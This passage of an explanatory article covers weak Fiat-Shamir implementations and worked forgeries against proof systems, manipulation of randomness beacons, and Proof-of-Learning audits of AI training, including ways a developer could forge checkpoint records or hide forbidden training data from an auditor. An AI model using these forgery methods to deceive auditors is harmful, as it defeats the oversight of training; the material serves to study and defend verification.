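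Anyone can find x by trying all eleven exponents with numbers this small, but she can't find it with realistic numbers. If she could, she could also compute z − c·x, the exponent behind a, which she didn't know when she picked a.

The weak form is safe for ordinary signatures because the signer publishes y before any forger starts work, but it becomes unsafe when the prover can choose the key and the proof together.

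Bernhard and colleagues found the weak form in Helios, an online voting system that a Belgian university had used to elect its president. Helios trustees decrypt the total of the votes without decrypting individual ballots, and each proves that he did his part correctly. The hash in this proof covered the trustee's commitments but not the value he contributed to the decryption, so he could compute the challenge first and solve for a wrong value that passed verification. The result would be a random number instead of a vote count, and nobody could tell which trustee was to blame. Trustees who knew the randomness used to encrypt every ballot and controlled one voter could announce any result they liked. Adding the missing values to the hash prevents these attacks and doesn't slow the system down.

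### Solving for a false total

The security company Trail of Bits described forgeries against several newer proof systems in *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022). It named this class of fault Frozen Heart, where "frozen" stands for the forging of zero-knowledge proofs. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) then surveyed open-source code and found 36 weak implementations affecting 12 proof systems. They examined a little over 75 implementations, according to their slides for a later talk, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024), so nearly half had the fault. One of the faults could have let an attacker create unlimited currency in a private blockchain protocol.

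The slides give a general recipe for such attacks. The attacker looks for a public value that the hash omits and the verifier's equation that uses it. She fills in the rest of the proof however she likes, then solves the equation for the omitted value. In the proof system Plonk, the public inputs enter this equation as a weighted sum, so she can choose all but one of them freely and solve for the last.

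The same recipe works on the earlier sum-check example, in which four values of g(x,y) = xy + 2x + 1 add up to 9 modulo 101. The honest prover's first message was the line 5X + 2. Many implementations save space by sending only the 5. The verifier can work out the 2 himself, because the line's values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total. Now suppose the hash covers the numbers that the prover sends but not the total. A cheating prover sends 6 in the first round and 7 in the second, and the challenges happen to be 7 and 20 again. The verifier will then use these equations:

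```
first line:    6X + b      with  6 + 2b = total
second line:   7Y + d      with  7 + 2d = 6·7 + b
final check:   7·20 + d = g(7,20) = 54     (mod 101)
```

She works backwards from the final check. It requires d = 15, which requires b = 96, which requires a total of 97. She claims a total of 97, and the verifier accepts. If the hash had covered the total, she would have had to choose it before seeing either challenge.

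OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes a fault of this kind in Jolt, which proves that a program ran correctly, and related faults in five other systems.

| System | Missing from the hash | What the attacker has to solve | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals for sum-check | A few linear equations | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's share of a total that must be zero | A few linear equations | 24 October 2025 |
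| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output | Non-linear equations | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | One linear equation in hundreds of bits | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | Public inputs | Linear equations | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Summary values for reads, writes and lookups | A quadratic equation | 5 March 2026 |

To show how serious the faults were, OtterSec challenged readers to use them to "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. Each fix took only one or two lines of code.

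### A challenge that only the verifier uses

Some random numbers play no part in the prover's answers, which makes it tempting to be careless about them. For example, the Plonk verifier has to check claimed values of committed polynomials at two different points. To save work, he combines the two checks into one:

```
(error in first) + u·(error in second) = 0
```

Here u is random. If either claim is wrong, at most one value of u makes the sum zero. But a prover who knows u in advance can choose errors that cancel. If u is 7, errors of −7 in the first claim and 1 in the second make the sum zero.

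Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, published in 2026, describe a verifier that made this possible. Its hash covered the public statement, so it wasn't weak in the sense that Bernhard and colleagues had described. It left out only W1 and W2, the two short proofs that the claimed values are right. A cheating prover could fill in everything else as she liked, compute u, and then solve two equations for W1 and W2:

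```
W1 + u·W2 = A
z·W1 + u·v·W2 = B − F1 − u·F2
```

The two points are z and v. The forger takes A and B from an honest proof of some other statement and computes F1 and F2 from the parts she has already filled in. The capital letters stand for points on an elliptic curve, but she can solve for them much as she would for ordinary numbers. The equations have a solution because z and v differ and u isn't zero. The verifier accepts the forgery every time.

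The researchers found the fault in September 2023 while auditing a verifier for the blockchain Linea before its release, and the maintainers of the underlying software announced it the next month. Since the prover never has to respond to u, a live verifier could have chosen u at random. A verifier on a blockchain can't easily do that, because it would need a source of randomness that nobody can bias.

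### Two faults on a running blockchain

Solana's confidential transfers encrypt token balances and use proofs to show that each transfer is valid. On 16 April 2025, a researcher reported that the program checking these proofs left some of their components out of its hash. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* on this fault, an attacker could have minted unlimited tokens or withdrawn tokens from any account. Auditors had already reviewed the program. While engineers were distributing a patch, they found a similar fault elsewhere in the code that needed a second patch.

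Eight weeks later another researcher reported a further component missing from the hash. This time engineers switched off confidential transfers the next day and disabled the whole proof-checking program on 19 June, according to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the second fault. The foundation knew of no attack that used either fault, and hardly anyone was using confidential transfers yet. zkSecurity, the company behind the second report, explains that the missing value was called a "challenge". The verifier usually generates challenges, but in this kind of proof the prover generates one of them, so the hash has to cover it like anything else she sends.

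OtterSec partly blames the way researchers publish protocols. Their papers usually describe a live verifier, who knows the claim before choosing random challenges, and leave the details of hashing to programmers. In a large system, the programmers of each module may assume that another module hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are under pressure to skip values that look harmless. Ordinary tests rarely reveal that a value was left out of the hash, because they run an honest prover, and random changes to a proof almost never produce a forgery.

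A partial remedy is to use the same routine to write the proof and feed the hash, so that nothing can enter the proof without being hashed. Binius64 was built largely this way, but its verifier received the public inputs separately, and the programmers forgot to hash them. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft internet specification, sets out how to encode the prover's messages for the hash, which should leave programmers fewer decisions.

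### A protocol designed to fail

Even hashing the claim and every message doesn't guarantee security, because SHA-256, unlike a random oracle, can be written as a program. Goldwasser and Kalai used this difference to construct insecure protocols in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*.

As a simplified example, suppose we modify a secure three-message protocol so that the verifier also accepts if the prover's first message is a program that outputs the challenge when run on its own text. This extra rule is harmless with a live verifier because the prover has to send the program before the verifier draws the challenge, and a random 256-bit challenge matches the program's output with probability 2^(−256).

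In the hashed version, the prover sends a program that computes SHA-256. The challenge is the hash of the program's text, which is what the program outputs, so she can pass with any false claim. If the hash also covers the claim, she writes the claim into the program. Goldwasser and Kalai's construction is more complicated, partly because it has to work even for hash functions that take more time to compute than the verifier has.

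No one would put such a rule in a real protocol, so practitioners mostly ignored examples like this.

### A circuit that predicts its own challenge

GKR contains no such rule. It uses sum-check to prove the output of a circuit made of layers of gates that add and multiply numbers modulo a prime. The verifier treats the output layer's values as points on a polynomial and tests that polynomial at one random place. Sum-check then turns the claim about this layer into a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. If part of the input is private, the prover commits to it at the start and shows at the end that the last claim agrees with the commitment.

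Suppose a circuit has two outputs and the prover claims that both are 0. The verifier considers the line whose value at 0 is the first output and whose value at 1 is the second. If both outputs are 0, the line is 0 everywhere. Otherwise it is 0 at no more than one point, so a random challenge almost always reveals that the claim is false.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov called their 2025 paper *How to Prove False Statements*. In its simplest form, the attack uses a circuit that works like this:

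1. It takes the private input and computes the commitment to it, exactly as the prover will.
2. It hashes the commitment together with everything else the transform covers, which gives the first challenge, t.
3. It outputs t and t − 1.

If t is 7, the outputs are 7 and 6, and the verifier's line is 7 − X. The line is 0 at X = 7, the only point he tests. But the two outputs can never both be 0, so the claim is false for every private input. The prover can follow the protocol honestly from then on, because every remaining claim is true. She doesn't have to predict the later challenges or try more than one commitment.

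The hash should also cover the circuit, and it is hard to build a circuit that contains its own hash. The attacker can instead design the circuit to take that hash as an input, then compute the hash once the circuit is finished.

The three researchers also showed how to turn any circuit into another that computes the same function but has an accepted proof of whatever false output the attacker wants. Testing what a circuit computes therefore can't reveal whether it has been altered in this way.

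In these attacks, the attacker designs the circuit for a particular hash function and commitment scheme. The researchers also describe versions whose circuit doesn't depend on either, but these require either a very deep circuit, which makes them less practical, or further assumptions about the cryptography.

### Who gets to choose the circuit

Cryptographer Matthew Green calls the attack "real (albeit wildly contrived)" in *How to prove false statements?* (Cryptography Engineering). In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) also considers it contrived and doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, but he thinks it rules out a general proof that the transform is secure. Goldwasser and Kalai had already ruled out such a proof for protocols in general, but the new attack applies to a protocol that people use.

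The danger depends on who writes the circuit. If everyone uses one published circuit that experts have inspected, an attacker has no chance to insert the trap. But some systems let users submit their own programs, and an auditor might let an AI developer supply the code describing its training run. The auditor would then have to examine how the code is built as well as what it computes.

Rejecting every circuit that computes the hash would rule out recursive proofs, which need such circuits, as Green explains in a Cryptography Engineering post. A recursive proof shows that another proof was checked correctly, and checking a hashed proof includes recomputing its challenges. A hash function too slow for the circuit to compute would stop the attack, but it would also prevent this kind of recursion.

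*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems where a program generates the equations the prover must satisfy. Hashing the program but not the equations is insecure, even though the program completely determines the equations. A program can be written to reproduce its own text, so it can hash itself, work out the challenges, and then generate equations that fit a proof prepared in advance. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable.

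Fenzi also proves that simply deriving the first challenge from the generated equations prevents this. The program then can't adjust the equations to a challenge it already knows, because any adjustment changes the challenge. The protocol becomes as secure as it would be if no program had generated the equations.

### Hash functions with a security proof

Some protocols are provably safe with particular hash functions, without assuming a random oracle. A false message in sum-check has only a few lucky challenges, such as 0 for the line 6X + 2 in the earlier example. To cheat in the hashed version, the prover needs a false message that hashes to one of its own lucky challenges.

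A family of hash functions is *correlation intractable* for a class of rules if, given a random function from the family, nobody can find an input to which the function and one of the rules assign the same value. If the class includes the rule that maps the prover's message to its lucky challenge, the prover can't cheat in that round. In later rounds, however, the rule also depends on the earlier challenges.

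In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues deal with this by using hash functions with a second, "lossy" mode that has relatively few possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly tell the two modes apart. The lossy mode allows few enough challenges that the security argument can rely on guessing the earlier ones in advance.

With these functions, hashed versions of sum-check and GKR are sound if *Learning With Errors* (LWE) is hard. LWE is the lattice problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many linear equations in them, each slightly wrong. The theorem assumes LWE is hard even for attackers whose computing time grows almost exponentially, which is more than cryptographers usually assume. It relies on plain LWE, so an attack that works only on the structured variants used to speed up lattice encryption wouldn't undermine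 it.

The theorem doesn't contradict the 2025 attack, because it covers GKR for computations with no private input, so the prover has nothing to commit to at the start. As far as Green knows, nobody can yet prove the same result for general-purpose systems that let the prover choose any program, and systems in use rely on ordinary hash functions such as SHA-3 instead.

These provably safe functions still need outside randomness. Jawale and colleagues draw a separate hash function for each round from a public random string. If the functions were fixed forever, false proofs would exist for them, and a cheater might already have one.

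## Where can a public challenge come from that neither side controls?

The challenge can come from dice rolled in front of witnesses or from an online beacon that many organisations run together. Most other sources give somebody a little control, usually because one person sees the result first and can decide whether to keep it.

| Source | Who could predict it | Who could steer it | What withholding does |
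|---|---|---|---|
| Seed that the auditor seals in advance | The auditor and anyone he tells | The auditor | Stops the audit |
| Coin toss between the two sides | Nobody, if both commit first | Whoever reveals last, by staying silent | Gives a second outcome if they start again |
| Public dice | Nobody, if the dice are fair | Someone with a loaded die | Witnesses notice |
| Beacon with one operator | The operator | The operator | The operator can skip a value |
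| Beacon that needs 11 of its 20 operators | Any 11 of them together | Nobody | Ten of them can delay a value but not change it |
| Hash of a future block in a blockchain | Whoever makes the block, just before publishing it | The same person, by discarding it | Gives a new value |

### The last person to reveal

After the bookkeeper has sealed her ledger, she and the auditor can choose the sample jointly. Each picks a random 20-digit number and publishes a hiding commitment to it. Then both reveal their numbers, and the last twenty digits of the sum become the seed. If either number is random, so is the seed, and the commitments stop either party from choosing a number based on the other's.

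But one of them has to reveal first. If the auditor goes first, the bookkeeper can privately add her own number and work out which fifty pages he will open. If she doesn't like them, she can claim her computer crashed and ask to start again.

Say an eighth of her pages are false. A random sample of fifty misses them all about once in 1,000 times, so her chance of escape, *p*, is about 0.001. If the auditor allows one restart, she has two samples to choose from:

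```
one outcome:     p
two outcomes:    1 − (1 − p)²        = 2p − p², or about 2p
2^t outcomes:    1 − (1 − p)^(2^t)   about 2^t · p while that is small
```

The last line applies when many people contribute numbers, the seed is the sum of the numbers revealed, and the last *t* contributors are her friends. Each friend can reveal or withhold a number, which gives 2^t combinations. With ten friends, she can choose among 1,024 samples and escapes 64 percent of the time.

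With only two parties, the easy remedy is to fail the bookkeeper if she stays silent. With thirty contributors, that rule would let any stranger among them fail her by staying silent. The organisers could instead take a deposit from each contributor and keep it if he doesn't reveal. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, points out that this also punishes people whose computers genuinely crashed. The deposit is also hard to set when the same random value serves several purposes, because nobody knows how much a manipulator could gain. Bonneau describes all beacons with several operators as essentially patches for the last-revealer problem. Richard Cleve showed in 1986 that ordinary message-passing protocols can't solve this problem if half or more of the participants may cheat.

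### Blocks that their makers can throw away

A blockchain is a convenient source because it publishes a new hash every few seconds or minutes, but whoever finds a block has some influence over the result. In Bitcoin, computers called miners race to find a valid block, which takes so much computation that producing a thousand and picking one would be expensive. The person running the miner that finds the block named by an audit sees its hash first. They can give up the reward and discard the block, which restarts the race.

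If she has a share *a* of all the computing power and discards every unfavourable block she finds, her chance of escape rises from *p* to

```
p / (1 − a·(1 − p))
```

That is about 1.33*p* with a quarter of the computing power and 2*p* with half. The project behind the drand beacon has a related objection to using Bitcoin as a source, which is that a handful of mining pools supply most of its computing power.

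Ethereum chooses who makes each block by lottery, with odds proportional to how much of its currency each participant has deposited. Time is divided into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. Whoever makes a block also signs the epoch number and mixes a hash of the signature into a shared random value called RANDAO. Only one signature is valid, so the maker can't choose it, but she can skip her turn. Someone who holds the last two slots of an epoch can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither, so she can choose among four values.

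According to *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024), the best use of this trick gives someone with 5 percent of the deposits 5.048 percent of the slots, and someone with 20 percent gets 20.68 percent. These gains are small, but they are long-run averages, and an audit happens once. Someone with 10 percent of the deposits holds the last three slots in about one epoch in 1,000, or once every four and a half days. She knows this at least six minutes before the epoch starts, because Ethereum draws the block makers that far ahead. If she may choose when to submit her ledger, she can wait for such an epoch and take the best of eight samples.

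In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) calculate penalties for skipped slots that would make honest behaviour close to optimal. They find that the necessary penalty depends heavily on the rewards a block maker can earn. If passing an audit is worth millions to her, a penalty based on trading profits won't stop her. Gaži, Quader and Russell (2025), in *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons*, note that many other blockchains also let a party resample the beacon's value and pick the best.

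### A beacon whose key nobody holds

drand has published random values since 2019. A group of universities, companies and other organisations called the League of Entropy runs it. In March 2025 it had 20 operators, by Bonneau's count, and any 11 of them could together produce the next value, which came every 30 seconds.

The value is the hash of a digital signature. The operators share one signing key, but none of them has ever seen it. A small version with three operators, of whom any two are enough, shows how they can sign without it. The key is the value at 0 of a secret line, and each operator holds one other point on the line:

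```
q(x) = 42 + 17x  (mod 101)        key: q(0) = 42

shares:               q(1) = 59       q(2) = 76       q(3) = 93
shares times 5:       93              77              61

operators 1 and 2:    2·93 − 77       = 109 = 8  (mod 101)
operators 1 and 3:    (3·93 − 61)/2   = 109 = 8  (mod 101)
key times 5:          42·5            = 210 = 8  (mod 101)
```

One share doesn't help anyone guess the key, because a line through one known point can have any value at 0. To sign a round, the operators hash the round number, which gives, say, 5. Each operator multiplies their share by 5 and publishes the product. Any two products determine the signature, 8, so the operators never have to assemble the key. In this toy version, anyone could recover the shares by dividing the products by 5. drand replaces the 5 with a point on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication.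 It also replaces the line with a polynomial of degree 10, which takes eleven points to determine.

No trusted person has to hand out shares of the key. As drand's *Cryptography* explains, each operator makes up a secret polynomial and sends every other operator one point on it. Each operator then adds up the points received to get a share. The key is the sum of everyone's secrets, a sum nobody has calculated.

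Ten operators therefore can't compute a value early, and since each round has only one valid signature, no operator can change the value by withholding his part. An attacker who knocks enough other operators offline can become the last one needed. drand's *Security Model* warns that he could then learn the value first and delay its release. This helps the bookkeeper if the auditor accepts ledgers until the value appears, but not if her deadline was before the round's scheduled time.

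Eleven dishonest operators would be far worse, because they could calculate every future value, and the published values would look no different. In February 2025 an operator reported a flaw, present since June 2024, that could have given one rogue member this power. The software let any operator send commands on behalf of the others, so a rogue member could have voted the others out one by one, lowered the number needed to sign, and recovered the key. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, writes that the developers released a fix the day after the report, and that nobody had used the flaw on any major drand network, since many people would have noticed an attack.

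The operators can also replace all their shares while keeping the same key, which makes stolen shares useless unless the thief already has eleven. The League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* schedules one such replacement for the last quarter of 2026.

### Random numbers from entangled photons

The US standards agency NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits at a time, typically once a minute. NIST signs each value and chains it to the one before, according to its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*. This stops NIST from changing a value later, but outsiders must trust that nobody there knew or chose it before publication.

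NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder built a second beacon, CURBy, to reduce the need for that trust. Its randomness comes from a *Bell test*. A laser produces pairs of photons with linked polarisations and sends them to two stations 110 metres apart. While the photons are in flight, each station randomly picks one of two measurement angles. Light takes about 0.37 microseconds to travel between the stations, and each station records its result before a signal at that speed could reveal the other's choice. Over many pairs, the results match in a pattern that photons could not produce if their results were fixed in advance. If nothing travels faster than light, nobody could have known all the results beforehand.

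Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe how they turn the results into a public value:

1. The university publishes the statistical test it will apply.
2. NIST runs 15 million trials in about a minute, sends the data to the university privately, and publishes their hash.
3. The university checks that the data contain at least 820 bits of unpredictability, then publicly commits to using the next drand value.
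4. When that value appears, the university uses it to distil the data into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits.

NIST knows the data before drand's value exists, and drand's operators never see the data beforehand, so neither can predict the result. In CURBy's first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded, and most took between 3.5 and 5.5 minutes. The detectors run for only about 17 hours a day because their cooling equipment has to be reset. NIST now offers CURBy as a free public service.

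The last-revealer problem isn't fully solved, though. According to Palfree's slides (2024), the university publishes the raw data only after extracting the random bits, so someone there could see an unwelcome result and report a failure instead. The public record would show the failed attempt, but an audit that used "the next successful value" would still give that person a second chance at a result they prefer.

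### Making the last contributor choose blind

A *delay function* takes a known minimum time to compute, however many computers someone has. In Unicorn, a scheme from 2015, anyone may contribute a number during a window of, say, ten minutes. The organisers then hash all the numbers together and feed the result into a delay function that takes two hours. The last contributor can still stay silent, but she can't tell whether that would help her until long after the window has closed, so her chance of escape stays at *p*.

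The usual function takes a number x and squares it T times in a suitable group, which gives x^(2^T). Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. This works only if nobody knows the size of the group, because anyone who knew it could use a shortcut.

The auditor doesn't want to spend two hours checking the answer. *Verifiable* delay functions therefore come with a short proof. With five squarings, for example, the claim is y = x^32. The verifier picks a random prime, say 5, and divides: 32 = 6·5 + 2. The prover sends w = x^6, and the verifier checks that

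```
w^5 · x^2 = y
```

Even for a billion squarings, the verifier raises only two numbers to modest powers. Real systems use much larger primes and get them by hashing x and y, which is the Fiat-Shamir transform again. The blockchain Chia has used a function of this kind since 2021.

The delay needs a generous margin. In the example, a contributor with hardware twelve times as fast as everyone else's could finish within the ten minutes. She could then choose among far more than two outcomes, because Unicorn doesn't make her commit to a number beforehand and she could test thousands in parallel.

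Bonneau and three colleagues proved in 2025 that any fair coin toss with a dishonest majority requires some kind of delay function. Existing protocols relied on stronger assumptions, but Ball, Christ and colleagues closed that gap in *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (2026).

### Dice in Colorado

Election officials use public dice rolls instead of this mathematics. In Colorado's 2025 audit, most counties had to upload their hashed records by 14 November, and the dice were rolled at a public meeting on 17 November. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) had announced the meeting a week earlier. Election judges from both parties then checked the selected ballots.

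Colorado has done this after every statewide election since 2017, and a voter doesn't need to understand elliptic curves to follow the procedure. The Colorado Secretary of State reports that no audit has found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction.

With dice, there is no last revealer who can quietly withdraw a number, but it matters who rolls them. State employees rolled them at Colorado's July 2022 meeting, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Random Seed for the Risk-limiting Post-election Audit* (2022). In Georgia in May 2026, twenty participants rolled one die each, according to *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026). This spreads the control, but each participant contributes only one digit, so if nineteen of them brought loaded dice, only ten seeds would be possible. If every participant instead rolled all twenty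 digits and they added the results digit by digit, one honest person with fair dice would be enough to make the seed random, provided nobody could leave a roll out.

### Proving which came first

Outsiders who need proof of order can use a *timestamping service*, which signs the ledger's hash together with the current time. But then they have to trust the service's clock and honesty.

An *append-only log* relies less on one organisation. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The log's operator could still rebuild the whole log undetected unless other people have kept copies of its recent hashes. In CURBy, several organisations include one another's hashes in their logs, so a cheat would have to rewrite all of the connected logs to backdate an entry unnoticed.

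A timestamp proves that a ledger existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. The bookkeeper could timestamp 1,000 different versions, wait for the seed, and show the auditor one that passes. If each version has a one in 1,000 chance of passing, she succeeds 63 percent of the time. She therefore has to register a single Merkle root with the auditor, under a name that ties it to this audit.

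The audit's rules must also constrain the auditor. drand publishes a value every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. If the auditor may pick any of that day's values after seeing them, he has a 94 percent chance, in the same example, of finding one that lets a friend off. The rules should name the beacon and the exact round in advance, as drand (2023) suggests for lotteries, along with the formula that turns the value into page numbers.

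They also have to say what happens if the value doesn't arrive. Suppose the rules switch to CURBy whenever drand is more than an hour late. Ten dishonest drand operators could collect the other operators' contributions, work out the value, and withhold their own contributions if the bookkeeper would be caught. She would then get a second sample from CURBy, and her chance of escape would be back to about 2*p*. If the rules instead say to wait indefinitely for that drand round, the ten can delay the audit but can't change the sample.

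## How can a trainer commit to a training run and have parts of it replayed?

A trainer can save copies of the model at regular intervals, publish one hash that covers them all, and let an auditor re-run a few randomly chosen stretches of training between consecutive copies. The main difficulty is that two computers often get slightly different numbers even when both run the training correctly. The auditor therefore has to accept near matches, and researchers have shown how to forge records that fall within the allowed margin.

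### What an auditor needs to repeat a training step

A model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. At each step the trainer takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and works out how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. These slopes together are the *gradient*. She then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that reduces the error. Many training methods also keep an *optimiser state*, such as a running total of past gradients. One common rule is:

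```
g  = slope of the error on this batch at the current w
z' = 0.9·z + g             (optimiser state)
w' = w − 0.05·z'           (parameter)
```

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts y as w·x. Its error is (w·x − y)², and the slope of the error with respect to w is 2x·(w·x − y). Training starts at w = 1 and z = 0. If the first batch is the example x = 2, y = 6, the slope is −16, so z becomes −16 and w becomes 1.8. If the second batch is x = 1, y = 3, the slope is −2.4, so z becomes −16.8 and w becomes 2.64.

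An auditor who has both numbers from the end of the first step can repeat the second without repeating the first. If he had only w = 1.8 and assumed z was 0, he would get 1.92 and wrongly accuse an honest trainer. So a checkpoint has to include the optimiser state. The auditor also needs the batch, the settings (such as the 0.05) and any random numbers the step used.

If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, a run of a million steps has 500 stretches and 501 checkpoints. She arranges the checkpoints in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. To check stretch 212, the auditor has her open the checkpoints at its two ends, re-runs the 2,000 steps from the first, and compares his result with the second. Neighboring stretches share a checkpoint, so if she joins parts of two different runs, replaying the stretch that contains the join won't produce its final checkpoint.

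If she slips in forbidden data only during stretch 212, the other 499 stretches still replay correctly, even though the data affected every later checkpoint.

### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of evidence in *Proof-of-Learning* so that the owner of a stolen model could show that she had trained it, and so that a company that spreads training over untrusted computers could check their work. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which examples went into each batch, together with hashes of the examples and the settings. This adds little work, since trainers commonly save checkpoints anyway.

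The verifier first checks the initial weights. They must either look like random draws from the stated distribution, according to a statistical test, or come with a Proof-of-Learning of their own. Otherwise a thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have had a lucky start. The verifier then replays some stretches and accepts each one if

```
distance(replayed weights, claimed weights) ≤ δ
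```

where δ is a tolerance he has set beforehand.

In each *epoch*, or pass through the data, he checks the stretches where the weights moved farthest, rather than choosing stretches at random. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, while a forger would have to make large jumps to reach the stolen model. They also argued that running training backwards from the finished weights takes at least as much work as training. They did not prove that every other kind of forgery would take as much work.

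### Why honest computers disagree

Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010.

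GPUs, the chips that train AI models, split each sum of thousands of products among many small processors. The order of addition can change the result, and it depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work, and sometimes which processor finishes first. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a model over four GPUs instead of two changed some of the words it predicted even before training started. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave identical results. Chips from different manufacturers also round some intermediate results differently, so fixing the order isn't enough to make their results match.

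When a training run is repeated, small differences in the weights can grow because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, could repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU, but different types produced fundamentally different models. An auditor with a different type of GPU therefore can't expect to reach the same model by re-running the whole job, but can replay a short stretch from a committed checkpoint and allow for a small difference in the resulting weights. Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage, but the stretches between them are longer and may need a larger tolerance.

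### Forging a record within the tolerance

Later in 2021, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) described forgeries that start from a finished model and its training data. The forger invents the intermediate checkpoints, then alters the training examples slightly until each replay falls within the tolerance.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including several of Proof-of-Learning's inventors, examined the attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that it worked only with loose settings, which a verifier could tighten. But they also found a forgery that took less computation and always passed the original test. It works because the tolerance, δ, is a fixed distance. If the invented checkpoints are much closer together than δ, the replay can't end far enough from the next checkpoint to fail.

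Suppose the tolerance is 10 units, and a forger claims that the weights moved 1 unit east during a stretch of training, but the replay moves them half a unit west. The results are only 1.5 units apart, so the verifier accepts the stretch even though the claimed movement was in the wrong direction. Fang and colleagues suggest limiting the gap to the length of the shorter movement, which is half a unit here, so the forgery would fail. This limit stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop all others, because nobody has a precise account of how rounding noise affects training.

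Fang and colleagues' second forgery exploited how the verifier chooses which stretches to check. If the verifier always checks the five largest updates in each epoch, the forger can compute five large updates honestly and invent smaller ones for the rest. The remedy, as with the ledger, is for the verifier to choose at random after the trainer commits. Fang and colleagues also recommend that the trainer commit to the data, so that a forger has to prepare all of it in advance and not just the batches the verifier asks to see.

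*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed Proof-of-Learning's robustness to forgery as an open problem. Proof-of-Learning is also designed for a forger who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer who wants to hide what went into a model has already paid for the training and may also be willing to pay for a false record.

### Initial weights and data order that the trainer can't choose

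Suppose a developer has trained a model on forbidden data and wants a record that shows only approved data. She could declare that training started from "random" weights that are in fact close to the finished model, then train honestly for the short distance that remains. Every segment of that training would replay correctly. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule this out. She might also steer the weights by choosing the order of the examples or by designing examples for that purpose.

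Choi and colleagues prevent both by deriving the initial weights and the data order from the dataset itself:

```
seed            = H( H(example 1), H(example 2), ..., H(last example), r )
initial weights = G1(seed)
data order      = G2(seed)
```

G1 and G2 are public procedures that expand the seed into as many random-looking numbers as training needs. The trainer chooses only r, a 32-bit number that lets her repeat an experiment with a different seed. Changing one character in one example changes all the initial weights and reshuffles the data. To design an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, she would have to know what the weights will be when training reaches it, but they depend on the seed, which depends on the example itself.

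The trainer computes the seed, which serves as the challenge, from her own data, much as in the Fiat-Shamir transform. She can therefore grind, trying different inputs until she gets a seed she likes. Varying the number r alone allows about 4.3 billion tries, and editing the data allows more. Grinding hardly helps her here, because she needs initial weights close to one particular model, and matching even the signs of 200 chosen weights would take about 2^200 tries.

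The auditor can also check the data order without replaying anything, because a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. In experiments with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, this effect was strongest at the first checkpoint after the model had seen the examples. Testing 1 percent of the examples this way would add about 1.3 percent to the original run's computation. The test detected fake checkpoints that Choi and colleagues had made by blending two real ones. It can't reveal data that the trainer never declared, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. The auditor therefore still has to replay some parts of the run.

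The dataset must also be complete before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning because its data aren't known in advance. Choi and colleagues call their tools an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure.

### A public audit of an outsourced training job

OVIG, a protocol by Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), combines replay with a public challenge. It is meant for a company that pays an outside provider to adapt an existing model to its own needs, a kind of *post-training*. The company owns the model, the provider is the trainer, and a committee with an odd number of members acts as the auditor. The procedure is:

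1. The owner publishes the task on a blockchain. It consists of the Merkle roots of the initial model and the dataset, the training method and its settings, the random seeds and data order, the number of steps, the spacing of the checkpoints, and a limit on how far a replay may differ.
2. The provider trains the model and keeps the parameters and optimiser state at each checkpoint. It then posts the root of the final model and the root of the ordered list of checkpoints.
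3. A hash of these two roots and a random value that appears only later gives the audit seed, which selects the stretches to check.
4. The provider opens the checkpoints at both ends of each selected stretch. Each committee member re-runs the stretch and compares the results.
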